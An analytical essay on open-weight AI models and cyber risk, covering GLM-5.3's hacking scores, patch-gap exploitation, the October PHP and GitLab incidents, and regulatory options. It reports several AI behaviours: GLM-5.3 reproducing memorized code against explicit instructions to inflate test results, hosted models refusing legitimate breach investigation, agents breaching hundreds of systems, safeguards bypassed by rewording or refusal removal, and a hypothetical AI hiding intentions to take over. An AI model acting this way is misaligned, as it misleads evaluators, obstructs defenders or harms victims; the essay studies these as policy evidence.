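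On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it made by training GLM-5.2 further, including on hacking tasks. The company said the model's hacking ability had grown faster than it expected. It held the weights back for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that only selected security partners could use it in the meantime. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training comes with the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release.

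The weights came out on August 28 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell the result. Z.ai's model card on Hugging Face has since shown about 410,000 downloads in one month. Some are probably repeat downloads.

### What the model can do

Z.ai published scores on three hacking tests. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known flaws. ExploitGym and ExploitBench measure the harder step of turning a flaw into an attack.

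| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 (hosted) | GPT-5.6 Sol (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in two hours each | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours each | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |
| ExploitBench, average progress on 41 tasks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

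GLM-5.3 matches the best hosted models at finding flaws but is well behind them at exploiting those flaws. The ExploitGym rows also give some idea of the effect of cheaper computing. Tripling the time allowed raised GLM-5.3's total by about a quarter. The better model made far more difference than the extra time, since GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours and GLM-5.2 solved only 39 in six.

These figures come from the developer, Z.ai, whose notes explain how it ran GLM-5.3 but not how the two hosted models were run. Outside testers broadly agree about the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported in November.

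The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring several steps across a simulated network. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Hosted models began making this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

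Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 often relied on memory, which makes some of the scores less trustworthy. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code reconstructed from memory. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. When the testers explicitly told it not to reproduce remembered code, it repeatedly did so anyway. Hosted models rely on memory in the same way, so this probably inflates all the models' scores on older open-source code.

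### How many months behind

The British institute AISI measured the capability gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by matching open models with earlier hosted models that had about the same scores and counting the months between their releases. It found that the gap had shrunk to between four and seven months, from six to ten for open models released from January to September 2025.

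In the first of two tests, AISI gave two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and taking apart compiled programs. Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally take an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty.

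The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes get past the step where it usually stops, and on average it got less far than the other models named here.

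Unlike real networks, AISI's had no people or software looking for intruders. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have underestimated them slightly. The narrowing is less certain than it looks, because the two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from only two models. AISI also warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

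CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, independently reached nearly the same conclusion. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking and well behind the strongest hosted models. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag problems, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, Mythos Preview 66% and GPT-5.5 about 70%.

CAISI's findings on refusals help explain why the forum users had so little trouble. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten tasks that simply told it to build an exploit. Its safeguards responded to a request's wording, which anyone can change.

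It is harder to say whether GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos. ExploitBench gives a model a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and measures how far the model gets towards full control. In CAISI's runs, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Kimi K3, another open model, later scored 32% in CAISI's testing. Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3, which is close to Mythos's score. However, Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's, so GLM-5.3 might score a little lower if CAISI tested it.

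By this measure, an open model nearly matched Mythos in under five months. But Barry combines several tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and puts GLM-5.3 level with the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos existed. Epoch AI finds that the gap across all abilities has averaged only four months since January 2026, so open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general.

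### The patch gap

When programmers fix a security flaw in open-source software, the corrected code often becomes public before users receive the update. The patch gap is the time between the fix becoming public and users installing it. During that time, anyone who reads the fix can work out what is wrong with the version users are still running. This used to take a lot of expertise, so few attackers did it.

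Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an unsophisticated attacker could now do this with GLM-5.3. They gave the model only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, each time producing a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12.

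Memorization can't explain this, because the fixes were newer than the model. Ament and colleagues reached GLM-5.3 through companies that host it, including Z.ai. They described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved just as an attacker would. No provider refused or interfered, so although the hosts could have intervened, in this experiment they offered no more protection than a private machine.

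Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier trials. A beginner would have to repeat some of that work or get it from somebody else. Once one person has built and shared the setup, though, everyone else pays only the $1,000 or so per attack, much as with the removal of refusals.

The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which the model combined with the one revealed by the public fix. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, repaired the second flaw on October 27 after Ament and colleagues reported it, so later attempts should be harder. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing. The $20.40 attack on Chrome described earlier was probably an easier task, since tests of that kind usually give the model a flaw to start from.

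The effect of a faster attacker depends on how long users wait to update. If an attacker starts work as soon as a fix becomes visible, a user is in danger from the moment the exploit is ready until they install the fix.

| Time from visible fix to installed update | Exploit takes 14 days | Exploit takes 2 days | Exploit takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16 days in danger | 28 days | 29.5 days |
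| 7 days | None | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 1 day | None | None | 12 hours |

Somebody who updates every week is safe from an attacker who needs two weeks to exploit a flaw, but not from one who needs two days. Somebody who updates every month was already in danger for much of the time, so the faster attacker less than doubles their time at risk. Faster attacks therefore cause the largest relative increase in risk for people who had been reasonably careful.

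Firefox and Chrome both ship weekly updates now, and Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to distribute them. This is a small case of path dependence in Page's sense, because users are much safer if they install a fix before it becomes public than after. Once an attacker has read the fix, developers can't make it secret again. Keeping code closed may not solve the problem for long, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos could work out fixes from finished Windows programs.

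### The October disclosures

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On October 20 its developers announced that an update for two critical flaws would arrive the next day. Silcock (2026) reports in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that they had planned to release it on October 22 but brought it forward after details leaked. The PHP Foundation accused one security company of leaking a video of the attack and another of publishing fixes six hours too early. By the time the official patch came out, attackers were already exploiting the flaws.

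The pair of flaws that became known as PHP2Shell affected thousands of sites, including those of Wikimedia, DeviantArt and much of the British government, and some Japanese banking systems. Silcock, a software developer who says he is no security expert, lists eight serious incidents within about a week. He also mentions sceptics who think PHP2Shell was overblown because AI-written exploits often depend on unrealistic assumptions.

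Another of the eight concerned GitLab, which programming teams use to store and manage code. The flaw got the maximum severity score of 10 and affected versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). Someone tried to use it against Alpine Linux, a free operating system whose developers run their own GitLab server. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes how the developers rebuilt the server and discovered that updating GitLab had not been enough, because another component still contained the flaw. A patch gap can therefore continue after an administrator believes it is closed.

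People started calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert gives this little weight because hackers were robbing cryptocurrency companies long before language models could help.

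The documented harm so far is fairly ordinary. Websites went down, some because their owners shut them down, administrators worked through the night, and attackers got into some systems before the owners could patch them. The possible theft at Binance would be by far the most expensive harm, but its connection to these events is the least clear.

### How much was due to open models

Security teams at Calif and Wiz independently found the most prominent flaws, those in PHP, using leading hosted models rather than an open one. Silcock names the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Calif was working within an OpenAI programme intended to help defenders.

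Human researchers also deserve some of the credit. An outside audit had found one of the two flaws in 2024, but the PHP Foundation set it aside, partly because nobody could see how to use it in an attack. Two years later, the hosted models found a way to exploit it. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) had also noted that researchers could find many of the same bugs as Mythos without using such a model.

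An open model could have helped at the next stage, when attackers turned the news of a flaw into a working exploit. Silcock thinks that people now use AI to analyse a program as soon as its developers announce a patch, and that defenders should assume an exploit is circulating from that day. The Firefox experiment shows that GLM-5.3 can do this kind of work, but not that anyone used it against PHP. The attackers could equally have used a hosted model or their own skill.

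Other critical GitLab flaws that summer allow a rough comparison. On August 20, Arghire (2026) reported in *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* that hackers had begun exploiting one soon after it became public. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights eight days later. Arghire (2026) reported in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* that hackers took one day to exploit another flaw in September. Attackers were already fast before the release, so their speed in October is poor evidence that GLM-5.3 was responsible. Two flaws are too few to show whether attackers became faster afterwards, and GLM-5.2 had already been available since June.

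In the week GLM-5.3 was announced, before its weights were public, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This is the nearest thing to a documented attack with open tools, but it may not have involved an open-weight model, because open-source agent programs can also run on hosted models.

Even if investigators proved that attackers used GLM-5.3, they would not know how much harm its release caused. Suppose they traced 60 of 100 break-ins to the model. If 45 of those 60 would have happened anyway, with a hosted model or an older tool, the release would have caused the other 15. Nobody has the data to do this calculation for October, which would require knowing both which model each attacker used and what else they could have done.

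Attackers' lack of skill may also have limited the damage. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that many of the AI-written exploits he and others had seen in real attacks were not very good. In his view, far more criminals wanted to use AI on a large scale than knew how to. If he is right, the effects of a release would appear slowly, because people need time to learn, build tools and share them. Two quiet months after August would therefore not have been very reassuring.

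### What each side predicted

Lambert collected several of the stark warnings made about Mythos in April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about careers and global problems, said that if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos", because attackers would learn of previously unknown flaws in nearly all software.

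A more modest forecast has held up best. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted on April 28 that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws in widely used software over the following months, with a higher risk of large disruptions and data breaches. This describes the GitLab attacks and much of what happened with PHP. But the forecast was about AI and hacking in general, and it would have been just as accurate if no open model had existed.

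Lambert, who studies and supports open models, disagreed in early October. He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that little seemed to have changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought security incidents would have risen, but only because existing trends would have sped up. He added that people who warned about open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that would probably prove wrong.

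PHP2Shell followed two weeks later. On October 30 Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, noting that he was not a security expert. He now thought that "fine" undersold what was coming for anyone who had not expected turbulence, and that the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable expense. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had reasonably described the situation as a new era of instability. He still disagreed with the idea of a catastrophe, citing the Firefox experiment. After finding an exploit, a criminal still has to get people to visit the page and then profit from what it collects.

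The main problem with Lambert's original argument is that he inferred what an open Mythos would have done in April from what GLM-5.3 did after August. In between, defenders had nearly five months of privileged access. Suppose a model of this class could find 10,000 serious flaws, and defenders had repaired 6,000 of them by the end of August. Criminals with GLM-5.3 would then have had 4,000 left to look for, while criminals with Mythos in April would have had all 10,000. A calm September could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the delay gave defenders time to repair enough of the flaws.

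Lambert could fairly reply that if any quiet period counts as proof that the delay worked, nothing could ever show that the April warnings were wrong. He does not seem to have made this argument. The warnings would be easier to judge if they had included a measurable forecast, such as how many hospitals would have to turn patients away. Lambert's own distinction between an acceleration and a step change is no easier to measure.

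The head start also had a drawback. When defenders repair a flaw in open-source code, the fix is public, and attackers can use it to find the same flaw in systems that have not updated. A programme that finds 10,000 flaws therefore protects people who update quickly but may leave slower ones worse off, at least once attackers have a model that can read the fixes. This interaction between the patch gap and the capability gap is perhaps the most plausible way that GLM-5.3 made the autumn worse, and it could have happened even if the model discovered no new flaws.

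Several parties to this debate have a commercial interest in it. Fasano and colleagues, who judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the abilities available to malicious actors, work for a competitor of Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open models with leading hacking skills three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement. Z.ai profits from the attention. Independent tests such as AISI's therefore carry more weight, though these interests don't make the arguments wrong.

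### Open models on the defending side

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders. It argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should not have to depend on a few companies for the best tools, and it offered to scan open-source projects for them. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company claims to have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media describes 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as medium to high severity, while Axios says more than 1,000 were high or critical.

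In the best-known example, Hugging Face used the earlier model, GLM-5.2, to investigate a July 2026 breach that involved OpenAI's models. Its staff had first tried leading American models, but the safeguards on those models blocked their requests. Someone examining an attack has to ask many of the same questions as someone planning one, and a provider's filter may not be able to tell them apart. An open model also lets a victim keep sensitive evidence on its own machines.

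The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded from this that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, called this overstated. He said attackers adapt faster than defenders, and gave the example of a ransomware gang that can change its methods in a week when a hospital cannot.

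SaferAI's own tests illustrate both positions. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, which is what worries Papadatos. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the test, much the same problem Hugging Face had.

The July case is good evidence that refusals can obstruct a legitimate defender at a bad moment. It is weaker evidence for releasing the weights of more capable models, because GLM-5.2 was already public and was good enough for the investigation. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, with a large staff of AI specialists and a business built on open models. Most hospitals could not set up a model with hundreds of billions of parameters during an emergency, although they could hire a company that had done so in advance.

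Vetted access to hosted models would be another remedy. OpenAI and Anthropic already let registered organizations use their most capable models for security work. Registering is a small inconvenience when a company is planning a review of old code. But a company that discovers an intruder needs help immediately, so it must have registered beforehand, and a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may never qualify. An open model is still the surest option for defenders without vetted access, though attackers can download the same one.

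## Deciding when to restrict: early limits or waiting for evidence

Governments can restrict open-weight models before anyone has proved that they cause serious harm, or wait for the proof. Waiting preserves the benefits of openness for longer, but developers keep publishing weights in the meantime, and no government can recall them.

### The American decision to monitor

In July 2024, the United States chose to wait. President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president on communications policy, to study models whose weights are widely available. NTIA considered restricting or promoting such models, but recommended monitoring them while the government built up its ability to respond.

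NTIA assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open-weight models add beyond that of hosted models and older technology. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also considered the benefits of open weights to competition, research and privacy.

Under NTIA's plan, the government would collect evidence, track indicators for each kind of risk, and set thresholds at which it would reconsider its policy. The plan does not specify those thresholds.

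By late 2026 the government was testing leading open models through CAISI, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But in January 2025 President Trump had rescinded the Biden order behind NTIA's study, as Özcan and colleagues note, and his administration has since encouraged open-weight models. The administration also proposed cutting the budget of CAISI's parent agency by more than 40 percent, according to The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026).

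The thresholds seem never to have appeared. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 could solve 39% of a set of difficult hacking problems, but the government has not said publicly whether 39% is acceptable or what it would do at 70%.

The decision to wait looks right in hindsight for the models of 2024, since nobody has traced a catastrophe to any of them, but it is harder to defend for later models. A policy of monitoring needs a threshold for action. Without one, it works much like a policy of promoting open models.

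### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act goes further than American law. It exempts most developers of free, open models from some of the paperwork it requires of others, but the exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25, exceeds that threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

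A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that it encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to later users, because open models are hard to monitor after release.

Two of the European rules work poorly for open weights. The Commission can tell a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer can only stop distributing the weights, not retrieve copies other people have already made. And under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who alters a model takes on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who do it don't take on those duties.

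In the United States, the main rules come from the states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarizes three of them. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

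These laws mainly require disclosure, and none bans publishing weights. Their size thresholds also leave gaps. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Llama 3.1 405B falls under the stricter European duties but not under California's. A revenue threshold can miss a small company with a very capable model.

Incident reporting is also weaker for open models, because a developer cannot report misuse it never sees. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a proposed structure for arguing that a model is safe, acknowledges that monitoring may not catch harm from later use of open models in time. State laws may not last either, since the Trump administration's framework of March 2026 called for federal rules to override them, according to The Progressive.

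### Alexander's case for waiting

The blogger Scott Alexander argued for patience in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). The month before, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, had signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. Alexander calls himself neutral. He doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, but thinks people worried about AI should not use up their influence pushing for a ban now.

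In his view, people resent any burden of preparing for a disaster, then react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once it has begun. Pushing for early action is therefore politically difficult, and he would reserve it for dangers where waiting for the first "foreshock" would be too late.

A takeover by superintelligent AI meets this test, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. Alexander thinks open weights add little to that danger as long as the best hosted models stay about six months ahead, since their developers would have time to give warning. Criminal hacking does not meet the test. Hackers already attack hundreds of people every day, and he expects that if open models made these attacks much worse, lawsuits, panic and a ban would follow long before the internet stopped working.

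Bioterrorism is the difficult case. Alexander observes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state biological attacks is zero, and that most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not scale. He argues that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He expects that an attack with anthrax letters will then kill two people instead of one, and that the government will "ban everything" in response.

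History gives this some support. The journalist Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, notes that even Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the crowded Tokyo subway killed only 13 people. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

Part of Alexander's argument is tactical advice for campaigners who would probably lose a fight against a large and confident coalition. A legislator who already has the votes for a modest rule need not wait just because campaigners have limited influence.

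### Whether the warning would come in time

The best counterargument, which Alexander raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempts between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would get people's attention anyway.

Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. The table shows the chance that investigators recognize no attempt as AI-assisted during those doublings. The rates are invented, and the attempts are assumed to be independent.

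| Recognized attempts per year | Effectiveness doubles every 4 months (3 years of warning time) | Doubles every 2 months (1.5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 22% | 47% |
| One | 5% | 22% |
| Two | 0.2% | 5% |

If AI makes attempts more common, as Alexander expects, the lower rows of the table apply and the risk of having no warning nearly disappears. But an attempt gives little warning about AI if investigators never find the attacker's laptop, or if they find an altered open model on it and cannot tell how much it helped.

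The first successful attack could also kill many people. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the effect of AI that lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

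A decade without such an epidemic would be 90% likely if the annual risk were 1.0%, and 98.5% likely if it were 0.15%, so it would provide almost no evidence about which risk was the true one. Failed attempts would be more informative, which is a good reason to investigate them closely.

The examples Alexander gives for his theory of politics are also less reassuring than they seem. He cites the attacks of September 11, 2001, Covid, and the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. The first two were themselves catastrophes. Before September 11, al-Qaeda had already carried out smaller attacks, killing more than 200 people at two American embassies in 1998 and 17 sailors on the USS Cole in 2000. Yet according to Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel (2026), senior officials in 2001 discounted the group despite a stream of CIA warnings, because they were preoccupied with hostile states.

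This year's evidence is mixed. According to *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), AI agents from four large American companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems. Industry leaders called for a slowdown, and OpenAI said it would pause training its most advanced models. That reaction was strong, but it was to agents that companies hosted themselves. The software flaws disclosed in October caused disruption worldwide, but by early December no government seemed to have restricted open weights in response.

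### What a late ban leaves behind

Even if the warning comes and the government immediately bans new releases, people keep the models they already have. Waiting to learn from a first harm therefore works only if future models pose a greater risk than the copies already released.

By the time of a ban, those copies may include models much more capable than the one that caused the alarm. If attackers need six months to learn to use a model and legislators need another six to act, developers have a year to publish better ones. If effectiveness doubles every four months, the best model available on the day of the ban will be eight times as effective as the one used in the first attack, or 64 times if it doubles every two months. If the first attack killed two people, as in Alexander's example of anthrax letters, the copies left after the ban could help someone kill 16 people at the slower rate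 or 128 at the faster one.

The ban fixes the set of models, but those models can still become more capable because people keep finding ways to get more out of old weights. For example, a small amount of fine-tuning taught existing models to reason at length.

An old model becomes less useful to hackers as software companies repair the flaws it can find, at least against people who install updates. For hacking, later releases therefore matter more than old copies, and Alexander's advice to wait holds up fairly well. But a recipe for a pathogen that worked in 2026 may still work in 2036 unless somebody has developed a vaccine or made the materials harder to buy. Old copies of a model that can provide such a recipe stay dangerous for longer, so the case for acting before release is much stronger.

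### The pre-mortem on a first attack

A government that decides to wait can at least prepare for the first attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work back to its causes. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and others, does this for a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

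The cases so far suggest what such mistakes might look like. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro with refusals that a simple technique could bypass. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their refusals removed. The American government measures models' dangerous abilities without saying what level would make it act.

Casper told Pazzanese that the group counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Some frontier AI laws use the same thresholds.

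He expects it to involve biology, chemistry or hacking, the areas that companies and government institutes already test. A bombing planned with a chatbot that killed 60 people would be large enough to count as major but would fall outside the kinds of attack the paper covers. Such a bombing is a real possibility. Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that American government investigators got viable plans for attacks, including mass-casualty bombings, from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, told her that they had started using AI years ago. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical and biological ones.

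Casper also expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded hosted one. An attack with a well-safeguarded hosted model would prove him wrong, but someone would have to decide beforehand which models are well safeguarded, since any model's safeguards look poor after an attack. If a model counts as poorly safeguarded because it produced a plan for investigators, all four of those chatbots qualify, and the prediction covers nearly every model people use. A ranking of safeguards published in advance would make the prediction much easier to test.

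Casper hopes the paper will help prevent an attack or, if one happens, lead to a better-informed debate that helps prevent another. The second aim fits Alexander's view of politics, that if a strong reaction is coming anyway, people should have good rules ready. According to the Breaking Defense article, the rules might otherwise be heavy-handed, including compulsory surveillance and limits on distributing models, so supporters of open weights also have something to lose from waiting. Bergen notes that the Iraq War, which followed September 11, helped bring some of Saddam Hussein's officials together with al-Qaeda.

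There are other ways to get evidence before a disaster. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to judge future risks only by past ones. They propose that one group of experts invent and refine catastrophic scenarios while insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. The federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, a precedent Carpenter (2026) cites in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. The prices would be rough, but a legislator could compare them with the cost of a restriction, which is hard to do with a phrase like "severe risk".

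### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, think the choice between open and closed is too crude. They propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe.

1. Government AI institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons agree on threat scenarios, tests and risk thresholds. Security agencies can contribute classified knowledge.
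2. The developer tests the model against them before release and sets out its evidence that the model is safe enough.
3. If the model stays below the thresholds, the developer publishes the weights for everyone. Özcan and colleagues expect this to remain suitable for most models.
4. If the model exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific value, only vetted researchers may download it, much as they apply for medical data from the UK Biobank.
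5. Other researchers can use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can run experiments without obtaining the weights.
6. Some models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers, and most of the world would then go without them.

The tiers can change as safeguards improve, and the scheme doesn't require anyone to withdraw existing models. Özcan and colleagues also want governments to set up incident reporting, run practice exercises and tighten control of dangerous laboratory materials, because some misuse will happen anyway.

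The fourth step is the weakest, since a vetted researcher who downloads the weights can leak them. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and someone posted them on a public forum within about a week. Suppose each approved person has a 0.2% chance of leaking a model in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is then about 4% with 20 people and 63% with 500. A contract would not help much after a leak. Özcan and colleagues cite reports of Chinese military use of Meta's models, which the licence forbade.

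Sandboxes avoid this problem because the weights never leave the developer's control. But they cost money to run, and some research, such as work on defences against fine-tuning, needs the weights themselves. The tiers also depend on reliable tests, and OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss showed how much a rating can vary with the tests a developer chooses.

The bigger problem is that the scheme is voluntary. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

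### Foreign models and concentrated power

A national limit has the same difficulty. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and 10a Labs traced 38% of the altered models it found to Chinese originals. If the United States had banned open weights last summer, criminals could still have downloaded GLM-5.3.

This is a good objection to restricting models that are no better than the foreign ones. It is weaker for the most capable models, which American companies host. AISI thinks open models trail those models in hacking by four to seven months, and attackers would gain that time if the companies published the weights. A national rule can briefly protect this lead, which gives defenders time. Chinese developers have also shown some concern about the danger. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and Moonshot removed hacking material from its model's training. Özcan and colleagues mention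 that Beijing might also decide to limit open releases for its own reasons.

Other critics worry about who gains from a restriction. Alexander writes that open weights are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. Everyone else uses a model on terms that a company can change. If AI becomes central to the economy, he thinks this difference could resemble the one between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". He thinks there would be other ways to stay free, but that they are fewer and harder.

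Ownership is less complete than this argument implies, because few people can afford the machines to run a large model and most would rent it from a host. But a customer who can move the same model to a competing host is still much better off than one whose only supplier can withdraw it. Some who make this argument also profit from openness, including Nvidia, which signed the letter.

An early restriction can also be hard to reverse, because it can concentrate power in a few companies. If those companies are the only suppliers for five years, their customers will have built their systems around them and potential rivals may have closed. Even a quick repeal would not by itself undo these changes. This is the same kind of lock-in that David described for keyboards. The risk is greater if the restriction covers all open models instead of a few dangerous ones.

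The third objection concerns research and defence. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, but admit there is little direct evidence for open-weight AI. The evidence from security is more specific. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) explains that the main cause of the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so keeping weights private did not prevent the attack. Hosted models refused to help investigate the breach, but Hugging Face still recommended that providers keep their safeguards. It also recommended having a vetted model ready on one's own machines for work that hosted models reject.

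A tiered system could allow for this. A ban on all open weights might have stopped that investigation, but a limit on the most dangerous new releases would not have, because an older open model was good enough for the work.

### Choices that someone can still reverse

Several measures can reduce harm without settling the argument about open weights for good. They differ in what they leave behind.

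| Measure | How someone can reverse it | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting rules | The site restores or removes a model | People keep earlier copies |
| Customer checks | The host relaxes or tightens them | The host may keep personal records |
| Delayed release | The developer publishes later | Users have lost some time |
| Patching | The developer corrects a bad patch | A public fix reveals the old flaw |
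| Screening of DNA orders | The seller changes its rules | Orders already delivered |

Hosting rules are easy to change, but they have the most effect in the first hours after somebody uploads a model, before other people have copied it.

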